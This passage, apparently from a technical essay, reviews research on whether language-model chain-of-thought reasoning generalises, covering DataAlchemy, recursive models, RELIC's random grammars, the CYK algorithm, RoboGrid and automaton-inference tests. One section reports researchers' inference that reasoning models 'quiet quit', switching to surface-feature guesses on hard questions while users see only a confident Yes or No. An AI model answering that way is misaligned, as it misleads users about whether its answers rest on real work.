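According to the paper's other theorem, the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially once a task's novelty passes a threshold. The proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The formula for the threshold also gives zero or a negative number, so there is effectively no threshold. The case that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

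### Objections to the conclusion

Zhao and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". They argue that it is structured pattern matching, bounded by the data a model saw in training, rather than genuine logical inference, and that the same principles extend to large pre-trained models. Their abstract, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, still describes it as a brittle mirage beyond the training distribution.

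In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the model is far too small and that the puzzles require computation, not reasoning. A reasoning model can detect that an approach isn't working and try another, but each letter puzzle has only one fixed sequence of steps. Goedecke also points out that the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who often reason badly outside their own fields. The later tests weaken the objection about size. The lack of alternative approaches limits what the failures show about models that search for solutions, but applying a known operation twice is a very basic part of following a procedure, and a model that can't do it has not learned the procedure.

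A stronger objection is that the models saw too few combinations. With sequences of two operations, every new combination is also a pair that the model has never seen side by side. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied small Transformers with six functions in sequences of two to six, so that new combinations could differ from the training data by degrees. Models did worse as the functions' positions and neighbours became less like those in training, even if the models had learned to write intermediate steps. Models trained only on final answers scored close to zero once no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. DataAlchemy has both problems. F1 F2 and F2 F1 are equivalent, which explains why models gave right answers with wrong steps, and a model trained only on F1 F2 never sees F1 in second place.

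The puzzles also do little to make a model learn a general procedure. A model trained only on F1 F1 can get every answer right by copying the original string. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that this kind of redundancy matters in a program-writing task. Their model learned to combine operations only if both the training programs had no shorter equivalents and the examples in the prompt ruled out shorter solutions.

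Rewarding correct answers isn't always enough either. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to solve chains of four string operations drawn from a set of 21, including rotations and letter shifts. After a warm-up on worked combinations, they solved about 40 per cent of new problems, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, raised this to about 50 per cent. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent even with twice as much training text, probably because the model found too few correct solutions to learn from.

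With suitable data, however, models do generalise beyond their training examples. The small Transformers in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), trained with rewards for final answers, solved every test problem that required following a chain of links, including problems more complex than any in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), which covers models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, training on pairs of linked problems rather than single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent for the smallest model and from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent for the largest. Only 0.43 per cent of the solutions examined reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate result. These results contradict the general claim that written reasoning vanishes outside the training distribution, but not the DataAlchemy scores themselves.

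A correct step followed by a wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the step. In the HUSP example, the wrong answer HFCU is a rotation of the written step UHFC, so the model may have used the step but applied the wrong operation to it. Altering the step and seeing whether the answer changes would test this. Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, describes such a test with small Transformers trained on two-step arithmetic. When the training examples were free of errors, changing the written step usually changed the answer, although a model that skipped the step could have fitted the training data equally well. With enough errors in the training steps, the models came to rely on the original problem instead. Quanta Magazine describes 2025 work by Weiyan Shi and others on large models too, in which 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps of leading open models had minimal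 effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

### Familiar steps in unfamiliar surroundings

The failure on F1 F1 is puzzling because the last step of the task is familiar. Once the model has written NOPQ, it must still apply F1 to those four letters. It completed steps just like this without error whenever the pair was F2 F1. The surrounding text is different, however, and now includes a prompt with two F1 labels.

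Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore base their bound on single steps and not on whole problems. A chain can go wrong only if at least one step does, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. A hundred steps that each fail once in 10,000 attempts give a wrong answer at most 1 per cent of the time, even if that chain of a hundred steps never occurred in training. Their theorem expresses this in terms of losses:

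loss on the final answer ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (sum of the losses on the steps)

Here k is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2 on that token and at least (ln 2)/k on average over the step. A small average loss therefore means that errors are rare.

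In the experiments on sequences of symbols, only models trained with written steps handled longer and new combinations. Success depended on writing out the current state at every step. The theorem applies directly only if the steps come from the same distribution in training and testing, and it adds a penalty if they don't. Here, a step includes everything the model reads before writing it. In DataAlchemy this includes the original prompt, so a familiar operation on a familiar string can still be an unfamiliar input.

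Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested what happens when a model can't see irrelevant text. Their recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem, solves it and passes only the answer back. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, it works out double(2) in one context and returns 4, then squares 4 in another. Arithmetic keeps only the last digit, so the square is 6 and the final answer is 7. An ordinary chain-of-thought model writes the same calculation as one continuous text and can see all of it at every step. Both models used the same Transformer design, with about 10.65 million parameters, and learned from the same expressions.

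Both models were nearly perfect on new expressions from the training distribution once they had enough examples. The researchers then trained them on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Length of calculation, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Chain of thought | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
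| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

At more than twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing a digit. The recursive model lost accuracy mainly when individual subproblems were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases raised its score in the last row to 85 per cent.

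To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned instead, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, the model had to calculate an intermediate value z, square it twice and add a second number. During training, the second number always brought the total back to z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, of which only the last digit, 1, is kept, and adding 2 gives 3. A model with z in its context can therefore copy it. In the test, the second number might be 5, making the correct answer 6. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 per cent, and 92.7 per cent of its answers were copies of z. The recursive model scored 87.3 per cent. Its context for the final addition contains only the 1, which could equally have come from a z of 1, 7 or 9.

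Five other planted shortcuts gave similar results. Across all six, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent and the recursive model between 86 and 99.7 per cent. The chain-of-thought model's errors mostly matched the planted shortcut, which is much more direct evidence of a mechanism than the low scores in DataAlchemy.

Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary Transformer can imitate the recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in parameters, so a lack of capacity was not the cause. The difficulty is that a learner that prefers simple rules may find a simpler rule when it has access to the whole text than when it has only the subproblem. Suppose the shortest rule that fits the training data using the whole text is shorter than any that fits it using the subproblem alone. Then that rule must sometimes give a different answer to a familiar subproblem when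 the surrounding text changes. If it never did, it would still fit the training data when applied to the subproblem alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

Because the recursive model sees each subproblem in isolation, any subproblem it solved correctly in training is guaranteed to be solved correctly inside any larger problem. In the letter puzzles, a model that saw only NOPQ and F1 at the last step could not confuse F1 F1 with F1 F2. Yang and colleagues did not run this test, and their training data already include the division of each calculation into subproblems, which is a substantial part of the work. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new subproblems, because isolating a label that never appeared in training doesn't reveal what it means.

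## Random grammars given in the prompt

When the prompt states the rules, a model no longer has to work out what an unexplained label means. In 2022, Finlayson and colleagues proposed this kind of test as a formal stand-in for instruction following. The instruction is a regular expression over the letters a and b, and the task is to decide whether a string matches it. In this notation, a* means any number of a's, including none, and a vertical bar means "or". For example, (aa)* means "accept only strings made up of an even number of a's".

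They fine-tuned ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that reads text character by character, on 1,000 expressions with 20 labelled strings each. They then tested it on 500 expressions for languages that did not occur in training. On average it classified 97.1 per cent of an expression's strings correctly. A program that applied the notation correctly would make no mistakes, so they also counted the expressions on which the model made few or no errors. It classified at least 90 per cent of the strings correctly for 89.6 per cent of the expressions, and all of them for 69.9 per cent.

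By the 90 per cent standard, the model mastered 91.9 per cent of the simpler class of regular languages but only 71.9 per cent of the rest, which typically require counting in cycles, as (aa)* does. It also mastered 95.1 per cent of languages with at most 64 strings of up to 14 letters, but only 57.5 per cent of larger ones. Finlayson and colleagues speculate that less precise instructions are harder for models, but a language with a thousand strings is defined as exactly as one with eight. A simpler explanation is that a language with eight strings is close to a list, and a model can do well by checking whether a string roughly resembles one on the list.

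The researchers then built a second set from the hard cases. A model trained and tested on this set mastered 65.6 per cent of the expressions. A model trained on the first set mastered only 23.4 per cent of the hard expressions, and one trained on the hard set mastered only 11 per cent of the first set. The last result is the most damaging, because the first set consists mostly of easier expressions in the same notation. A model that had learned to read regular expressions would have found them easy. (GPT-3, given examples in the prompt and no training, did no better than guessing.)

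### Two hundred random grammars

Petty and colleagues extended the idea to context-free languages and tested existing models with no special training for the task. Their paper on RELIC appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, but they ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025.

Each grammar starts from four numbers: how many terminals it has, how many category symbols, how many rules that turn a category symbol into one terminal (such as NT97 → t75), and how many that turn one into two category symbols (such as S → NT97 NT1). A program draws the rules at random and then deletes those that can't contribute to any string. From about 1,000 grammars, the researchers kept the 200 in which the four numbers were least correlated, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. All four numbers are below 500.

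To make a valid string, the program starts from S and chooses among the applicable rules with equal probability. It is set to make ten valid strings of each length from 1 to 50, though some grammars can't produce that many. To make an invalid string, it picks terminals at random and discards the result if the grammar can generate it. The researchers left out the near misses that their software can also make, because the models already did badly without them.

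A small part of the test is trivial. S always turns into two category symbols and no rule deletes anything, so none of these grammars can generate a string of one symbol. The string in the paper's sample prompt is the single symbol t64, so a solver who notices this restriction can answer No without searching.

The prompt lets the model use any strategy and specifies that the grammar is in Chomsky normal form, meaning every rule produces either one terminal or two category symbols. This form suits a standard algorithm that always finds the right answer.

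### Ten splits for four letters

The algorithm, called CYK after Cocke, Younger and Kasami, works out which category symbols can produce each part of the string, starting with single letters and moving on to longer parts. To check whether a symbol can produce a part, it splits the part in two in every possible way and looks for a rule that rewrites the symbol as a pair of symbols that can produce the two pieces. It has already worked out which symbols can produce each piece, because the pieces are shorter.

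Here is the complete calculation for aabb with the five-rule grammar (S → A B, S → A C, C → S B, A → a, B → b):

| Part of the string | Splits to check | Symbols that can produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a (twice) | none | A |
| b (twice) | none | B |
| aa | a + a | none |
| ab | a + b | S, by S → A B |
| bb | b + b | none |
| aab | a + ab, aa + b | none |
| abb | a + bb, ab + b | C, by C → S B |
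| aabb | a + abb, aa + bb, aab + b | S, by S → A C |

There are ten splits in all. S can produce the whole string, so the answer is Yes. For abab the algorithm also checks ten splits, finds no symbol that can produce the whole string, and returns No. The algorithm doesn't need the special argument about which letter comes first that ruled out abab earlier, and it works the same way for every grammar in this format.

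A string of n symbols has (n³ − n)/6 splits, which is 20 for five symbols, 560 for fifteen and 20,825 for fifty. If the grammar has 500 rules with two category symbols on the right, and the algorithm compares every split with every rule, fifty symbols require about 10.4 million checks.

The plain method never needs more than this. A better program looks up only the rules that match the two halves, and it can quickly dismiss many splits because many parts of a string can't be produced by any symbol. According to *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* (2026), CYK takes cubic time regardless of the grammar, whereas the Earley parser needs only quadratic time if the grammar is unambiguous and linear time for a broad class of deterministic grammars. There is no particular reason to expect a random grammar to meet either condition.

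### What the algorithm costs in written steps

An ordinary computer makes ten million simple checks in well under a second. A language model that has to write out its work, at ten tokens per check, would need 100 million tokens. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o3 as able to write at most 100,000 tokens in one response. Even if o3 found the relevant rules without writing anything down, and spent just five tokens on each of the 20,825 splits, it would slightly exceed that limit.

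A Transformer does some computation internally for every token it writes, so it may need fewer written steps than this. Petty and colleagues use complexity theory to derive limits for a method that works on every grammar and string. The number of steps must grow at least in proportion to G · ℓ^1.7 and need not grow faster than G · ℓ⁶, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Lengthening a string from 5 symbols to 50 therefore multiplies the lower limit by about 50 and the upper limit by a million. Even at the lower limit, a model can't use the same number of steps for long strings as for short ones and still get them right in general.

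Individual questions can take much less work. A derivation of a string with 50 symbols has 99 steps, 49 that add a symbol and 50 that produce a terminal. A model that happened to try the right rules first could prove that the answer is Yes in a page or two. Some invalid strings are also easy to reject, for example because no string derived from S can begin with their first terminal. Questions take a lot of work when many partial derivations look promising but almost all of them fail.

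Models should have enough computation to parse short strings, but they also make mistakes when they fill in a small table. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) asked two models to write out the CYK table for strings of five to eight symbols, which have between 20 and 84 splits. The grammar was very simple and the prompt included worked examples. Of the entries OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B wrote, 94 per cent were correct, but it left out 41 per cent of those it should have written. Google's Gemma-3-27B found only 35.5 per cent of the correct entries, and most of what it wrote was wrong. A single omission can change the final answer. For example, without the C for abb in the table above, aabb would seem invalid.

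### The scores

The table gives each model's accuracy on RELIC, averaged so that valid and invalid strings count equally. Chance is 50 per cent. The last column is macro F1, which is lower when a model gives the same answer too often. On equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, a model that always answered No would have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a macro F1 of about 33.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
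| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1 | 44.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 | 29.6 |

The first five are from OpenAI. Two of them, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, trained to write a long hidden chain of thought before they answer. The bottom three did about as well as a model that ignores the question. The DeepSeek model's result may be a poor measure of its ability, because the researchers cut it off after 2,048 tokens, which is very short for a model that reasons at length. They limited the Gemma models to 4,096 tokens and set no limit for the OpenAI models.

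Surprisingly, gpt-4.1 scored 9.5 points below the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. The standard errors are 4.5 and 1.9 points, so the gap is not very certain. As strings got longer, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano answered Yes more often, until nearly all their answers were Yes at 50 symbols, while gpt-4.1 answered No to most strings of every length. These answers depend more on a default response than on the particular grammar.

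Accuracy fell steadily as grammars grew. A tenfold increase in the number of two-symbol rules lowered o3's accuracy by about 24 percentage points in the researchers' regression. Near 500 such rules, every model was at chance or below. The number of different terminals had much less effect, which makes sense because a larger vocabulary doesn't by itself create more ways to combine the parts of a string. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols depending on the model. Length reduced accuracy more in larger grammars.

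An overall score such as 70.4 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. RELIC covers every length up to 50, so about 70 per cent of its lengths are beyond the range where accuracy drops. The same models would have scored much higher on a version that stopped at ten symbols and fifty rules.

Even among grammars of similar size, most of the models tended to do poorly on the same ones, so some random grammars must have a structure that makes them harder than their number of rules suggests. Petty and colleagues don't identify the cause, but one possibility is the number of false starts that a grammar allows.

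### Fewer tokens on harder questions

As the strings got longer, the average number of tokens the models wrote rose more slowly than string length, peaked at roughly 10 per cent of the models' token limits, and then fell. A model that applied a correct general method would keep writing more as the strings got longer.

The GPT-4.1 models' written reasoning changed as the questions got harder. On a string of five symbols, gpt-4.1-mini listed all four ways to split it, tried the rules for each half and found a complete derivation. On harder questions, the models often relied on features that prove nothing, such as the length of the string. The DeepSeek model rejected one string because it lacked the symbol t27, which appears nowhere in the grammar. The string was invalid, so the answer was counted as correct.

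To measure the change, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the GPT-4.1 models' responses as attempts at a full derivation or proof, or as guesses from surface features. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements on 83 per cent of 62 sampled responses. The share of responses attempting a full derivation or proof peaked at short lengths and then dropped quickly, at about the point where the number of tokens peaked. Petty and colleagues warn that the classification may be too generous, since a response can attempt a derivation and still contain errors that GPT-5 overlooked.

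OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rise and fall in a similar way. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switch to guessing, and call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only Yes or No can't detect it. The models' accuracy on the hardest questions supports the inference, because it is close to chance and would be high if most of the short responses contained valid proofs. A low token count alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because some invalid strings have short disproofs.

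The models had room to continue past the early peak. Accuracy was already falling at lengths where the whole table has at most 560 splits. At ten tokens per split, the table would take 5,600 tokens, far fewer than o3 can write. Running out of space therefore can't explain the first part of the decline, although it could explain failures at 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues believe that the models could do better on hard questions with better strategies, but they didn't test a prompt that described the algorithm or told the models to keep going. The errors in short CYK tables suggest that continuing for longer might not be enough.

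### Training on the answers

To test whether the small models had failed because they misunderstood the prompt, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned the two Gemma models on questions from 100 of the grammars, using 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation. After five passes through the data, with five separate runs for each model, accuracy had not improved by a statistically significant amount. They conclude that misunderstanding the task wasn't the main problem.

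The experiment is weaker evidence on whether models can learn the task, because the training examples contained only the correct Yes or No, without reasoning, and so taught the models to answer immediately. A Transformer that answers immediately passes the input through a fixed number of layers, however long the string is. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can solve context-free recognition in general. The models could still have learned shortcuts that work on random invalid strings, and it is mildly surprising that they didn't. Petty and colleagues suggest training on full derivations or exhaustive searches instead.

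*Reasoning Core* (2025) is a collection of automatically generated problems for reinforcement learning. In one task, the model is given a random context-free grammar and a string, and must decide whether the string has one derivation, several or none. In another, it must write out the derivation as a tree. Later models may therefore have already practised the same exercise used in RELIC.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

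Petty and colleagues also compared RELIC with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which consist of difficult questions about academic subjects, and with IFEval and IFEvalCode, which measure how well models follow instructions in text and in programming. They scored each model on RELIC by the longest strings it could classify with accuracy reliably above its minimum. Models that handled longer strings generally did better on the other tests too. The researchers take this as evidence that low RELIC scores reflect reasoning ability and not just an unfamiliar format.

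The comparison is weak evidence because it has at most eight models, ranging from one with a billion parameters to o3. Across such a wide range, almost any two sensible tests will agree, since larger and more heavily trained models are better at nearly everything. It would be more informative to know whether RELIC separates models that score alike on the other tests. The reversal between gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini in overall accuracy suggests that it sometimes does, but that the direction of the difference reflects their tendencies to answer Yes or No more than their reasoning.

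### Newer models on related tasks

Every RELIC score in the 2026 paper is for a model from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence about somewhat newer models comes from a follow-up on translation. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) put a grammar for two invented languages in the prompt. Each rule has two right-hand sides, one per language, so a sentence and its translation share a single derivation. The grammars had from 25 to almost 10,000 rules, the sentences had from 3 to 50 words, and only an exact translation counted as correct.

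GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Their accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew to thousands of rules, and less sharply as sentences got longer. The drop on large grammars probably has a different cause from the one in RELIC. Much of a large translation grammar is vocabulary, and the most common errors were choosing the wrong target-language word, inventing a word, or leaving one untranslated. These are mostly failures to find an entry in a long list. Changing the order of subject, verb and object had almost no effect, so GPT-5 could apply the structural rules. The alphabet had a large effect, even though all the words were invented. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic, worse again with Hebrew, and very badly with Hebrew that marks vowels.

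Dong and colleagues tested twelve models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 115 problems about formal languages and abstract machines. Most problems ask for several facts about how a machine runs, such as the number of steps and the final state, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The best model, o3, got 27.8 per cent of the problems entirely right and 56.3 per cent of the individual parts. GPT-5 got 20 per cent of the problems and 50.9 per cent of the parts.

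The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that performance falls strictly as languages become more complex. o3 scores 33.3 per cent on regular languages, 20.7 and 28.6 per cent on two kinds of context-free language, 25 per cent on context-sensitive languages and 21.7 per cent on the most general class. Each class has only about 20 to 30 problems, so one more correct answer changes a score by around four points. The paper's sample problem also raises doubts about the answer key. It gives a machine two different moves for the same state and letter, with only brief comments to suggest when each applies. The checking program chooses between them using the machine's history, so a model that chose differently would be marked wrong even though the listed rules permit its choice.

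Ordinary programs solved the problems in less than a millisecond, while o3 took an average of 21 to 77 seconds, depending on the class, and GPT-5 took 47 to 122. Scores rose with more attempts or more room to reason and did not level off, but Dong and colleagues estimate that making the models reliable enough for practical use would be prohibitively expensive.

A model could avoid most of this computation by writing a parser and running it. RELIC's prompt allows any reasoning strategy, and some responses contained programs, but the models couldn't run them. The CYK algorithm takes about twenty lines of code, and RELIC's grammars are already in the form it needs. A model with a code interpreter would therefore have to write only a few hundred tokens, whether the string had 5 symbols or 50. Petty and colleagues don't report such a condition. A high score would show that the model knows a textbook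 algorithm and can apply it to a new grammar, which is useful but different from carrying out the search itself.

### Writing programs in a new grammar

In recognition tasks, a model judges a string it is given. AI agents more often have to produce strings that obey a format. When an agent calls a tool, for example, it must write a command in the format the tool's developer specified in the prompt, and one missing bracket can make the command fail. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called RoboGrid. The prompt defines a small programming language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The language has loops and conditions that can be nested.

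In the main experiment, meaningless strings replace the language's keywords. The word that begins a loop might be v_takv, and the model can learn this only from the grammar. The three tasks, each with 200 examples, are judging whether a program is valid, writing any program that takes the robot from a starting state to a goal, and translating detailed English instructions into a program with the same structure.

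Li and colleagues assess the programs at three levels. A program is valid if a standard parser accepts it. It is behaviourally correct if it also leaves the robot in the same final state as the reference program. It is semantically correct only if its structure is identical to the reference program's. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models, with control structures nested up to ten deep.

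| Model | Judging validity | Goal: valid | Goal: reached | Instructions: valid | Instructions: same final state | Instructions: same structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
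| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini wrote a valid program every time in the second task, so the best models can use a grammar they have never seen. But that task can be solved without the difficult parts of the language. In one example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and must reach (0, 46) facing west. The program only needs to move it forward 46 steps and turn it left, without loops or conditions. The third task doesn't allow models to avoid the difficult parts, and the share of valid programs drops by about a third even for these two models.

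On the third task, GPT-5-mini's programs reached the right final state ten times as often as they had the right structure, which is why the last two levels need separate attention. One common cause is that models simplify arithmetic. When told to repeat something "((4 times 0) plus 4) times", a model may write 4. This violates the prompt's requirement for the exact structure, but a user would rarely object.

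However, reaching the same final state is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li and colleagues run each program from only one starting state. If the robot never holds a key during that run, a program can leave out everything inside the condition "if holding the key" and still pass. The share of programs that are right for practical purposes probably lies between the two scores.

### Depth, keywords and length

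Li and colleagues ran more detailed tests on the third task with Mimo-V2-flash, a model from Xiaomi. With structures nested at most two deep, 42 per cent of its programs were valid and 39 per cent had the right structure. At a maximum depth of twenty, the figures were 10 and 0.5 per cent. Without written reasoning, validity at depth two fell to 9.5 per cent. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help. At depth ten, 21.5 per cent of programs were valid with no examples and 21 per cent with five.

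The researchers interpret the decline as a failure to keep track of nested structures. That is plausible, but deeper programs are also longer, because each loop or condition can contain several statements, which can themselves contain more. A model that got every statement right 99 per cent of the time would complete a program of 200 statements without an error only 13 per cent of the time, regardless of nesting. Comparing deep and shallow programs of equal length would separate the two explanations. Adding an "otherwise" branch to every condition cut validity from 21.5 to 13 per cent, which suggests that the difficulty lies in structure rather than arithmetic or vocabulary, but these branches also make programs longer.

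Li and colleagues also claim that performance declines sharply without familiar keywords, and that models therefore rely more on the meanings of words like "loop" than on the grammar. Their figures don't support this. Of Mimo-V2-flash's programs, 21.5 per cent were valid with meaningless keywords and 24.5 per cent with English ones. The share with the right structure was 9 per cent with meaningless keywords and 10.5 per cent with English ones. If both tests used 200 programs, as the main experiment did, the differences are only six programs and three, which chance could easily produce. The more natural reading is that the model did badly with both sets of keywords for reasons that had little to do with their meanings.

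For agents, software can remove the first kind of error. Tools such as XGrammar and SynCode track the grammar as the model writes and block any token that would break it. But they guarantee only that the output is valid. In the third task, fewer than half of GPT-5.2's valid programs left the robot in the right state, compared with 88 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Typical mistakes included reversing a condition, miscalculating a number of steps, stopping before the last action, and repeating a whole block of code, which can all occur in a program that obeys the grammar.

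## Working out the rules from examples

RELIC and RoboGrid give the grammar in the prompt, so a model only has to apply it. In other tests, the prompt gives example strings and the model has to work out the rule. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, using some of the simplest non-trivial rules. The language models they tested did worse than a program that just looks up what followed the last few symbols when those symbols occurred earlier in the prompt.

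### A machine with three states

The rules in this study are deterministic finite automata, which are finite-state machines where the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and a string belongs to the language if the machine ends in one of them.

One of the machines adds up letters, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, and accepts a string if the total is divisible by 3. It doesn't need to remember the total, only the remainder after division by 3, so three states are enough. It starts at remainder 0, which is also its only accepting state. This is what happens when it reads bcabbb, with an output of 1 whenever the string so far is in the language:

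| Letter read | b | c | a | b | b | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An output of 0 means the remainder could be 1 or 2, and someone who sees only letters and outputs has to work out which from earlier letters. In a machine with one accepting and one rejecting state, the output would always identify the state, so Gupta and colleagues chose three states as the simplest interesting case.

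### Drawing from every machine of one size

A tester who invents a puzzle by hand can't rule out that it's a variation on something in the training data. Gupta and colleagues avoid this guesswork by defining a complete set of languages and drawing from it at random.

With three states and three letters, a machine's transition table has nine entries, each of which can be any of the three states, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables. Each state can be accepting or not, which multiplies the number by eight, to 157,464 machines. Swapping the names of the two states other than the starting one doesn't change which strings a machine accepts, and counting such pairs once leaves the 78,786 machines that the researchers report. They also discard machines that accept everything or nothing, or have an unreachable state. Some of the remaining machines accept the same strings as each other, leaving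 about 42,000 distinct languages.

A large training corpus could contain all of these, and the researchers acknowledge that the set is too small to guarantee that most are absent. But random sampling limits how much memorised languages can affect the results. If a model had memorised a thousand of them, a random draw would pick one about once in forty attempts, too rarely to change the average much. We can't make the same calculation for a handmade puzzle. As with random grammars, though, the task itself is familiar. A public benchmark, RegBench, already tests models on inferring automata from examples, and *ZeroS* (2026) uses it to compare model architectures.

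### Two tasks and a lookup program

In the completion task, the model receives 30 ten-letter strings that the machine accepts, then the first five letters of another string. It must add between one and five letters so that the machine accepts the result. In the output task, the model receives one 30-letter string, with the machine's output after each of the first 29 letters, and must predict the output after the last letter.

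The simplest prompt for the output task contains only a request for the next element of a sequence. Others add some explanation or an instruction to reason step by step. The most elaborate describes the machine as a house with three rooms, each with red or green walls and three portals, where each portal always leads to the same place. The rooms are the states and the colours are the outputs, so this prompt conveys what sort of rule to look for without technical terms.

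The simple baselines are n-gram programs, which predict the next symbol from the previous n − 1. Suppose the rule is "an even number of a's" and the prompt is a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a. A 5-gram program searches earlier in the prompt for the last four symbols, 1a0a, and correctly predicts the symbol that followed them, 1. If it finds no match, it searches for a shorter ending. The programs look up endings in a similar way for the completion task.

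The table shows each model's average accuracy, in per cent, with its best prompt. The figures come from *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Explain Limits of LLMs* (2025), the expanded version of the study.

| Method or model | Completion | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search through all three-state machines | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 5-gram | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
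| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Most common ending | 84.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-7B | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.4 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini | 69.8 | 92.4 |
| Random string, or always the same output | 53.3 | 68.9 |

The open models were tested on 1,000 machines each, but Claude, GPT-4o and usually o3-mini were tested on only 30, so the scores for these three are uncertain by about four or five points either way. Even so, the completion results are poor. The "most common ending" program ignores the five letters it is supposed to complete and adds a common ending from the examples, yet it did at least as well as every language model in the table. It succeeds because many random machines have letters or short sequences that lead to the same state from any starting state.

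GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini could read the strings, since they made no mistakes when Gupta and colleagues stated a simple rule and asked whether strings matched it. But separating the letters with commas, which doesn't change the underlying language, lowered Qwen-2.5-coder-7B's completion score from 79.5 to 60.7 per cent and GPT-4o's from 72.1 to 66.8. With up to 600 examples instead of 30, the Mistral model roughly caught up with the 6-gram program on the output task but never beat the best n-gram.

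### Where the lookup runs out

The remainder machine shows what the models were doing. After an output of 1, the remainder must be 0, so the next letter determines the next output. The letter a never changes the remainder, so the output stays the same. A program that looks at only the last output and the next letter can therefore handle five ninths of all cases. In the other four ninths, the last output was 0 and the next letter is b or c, so a program has to go back to the most recent 1 and add up the letters since then.

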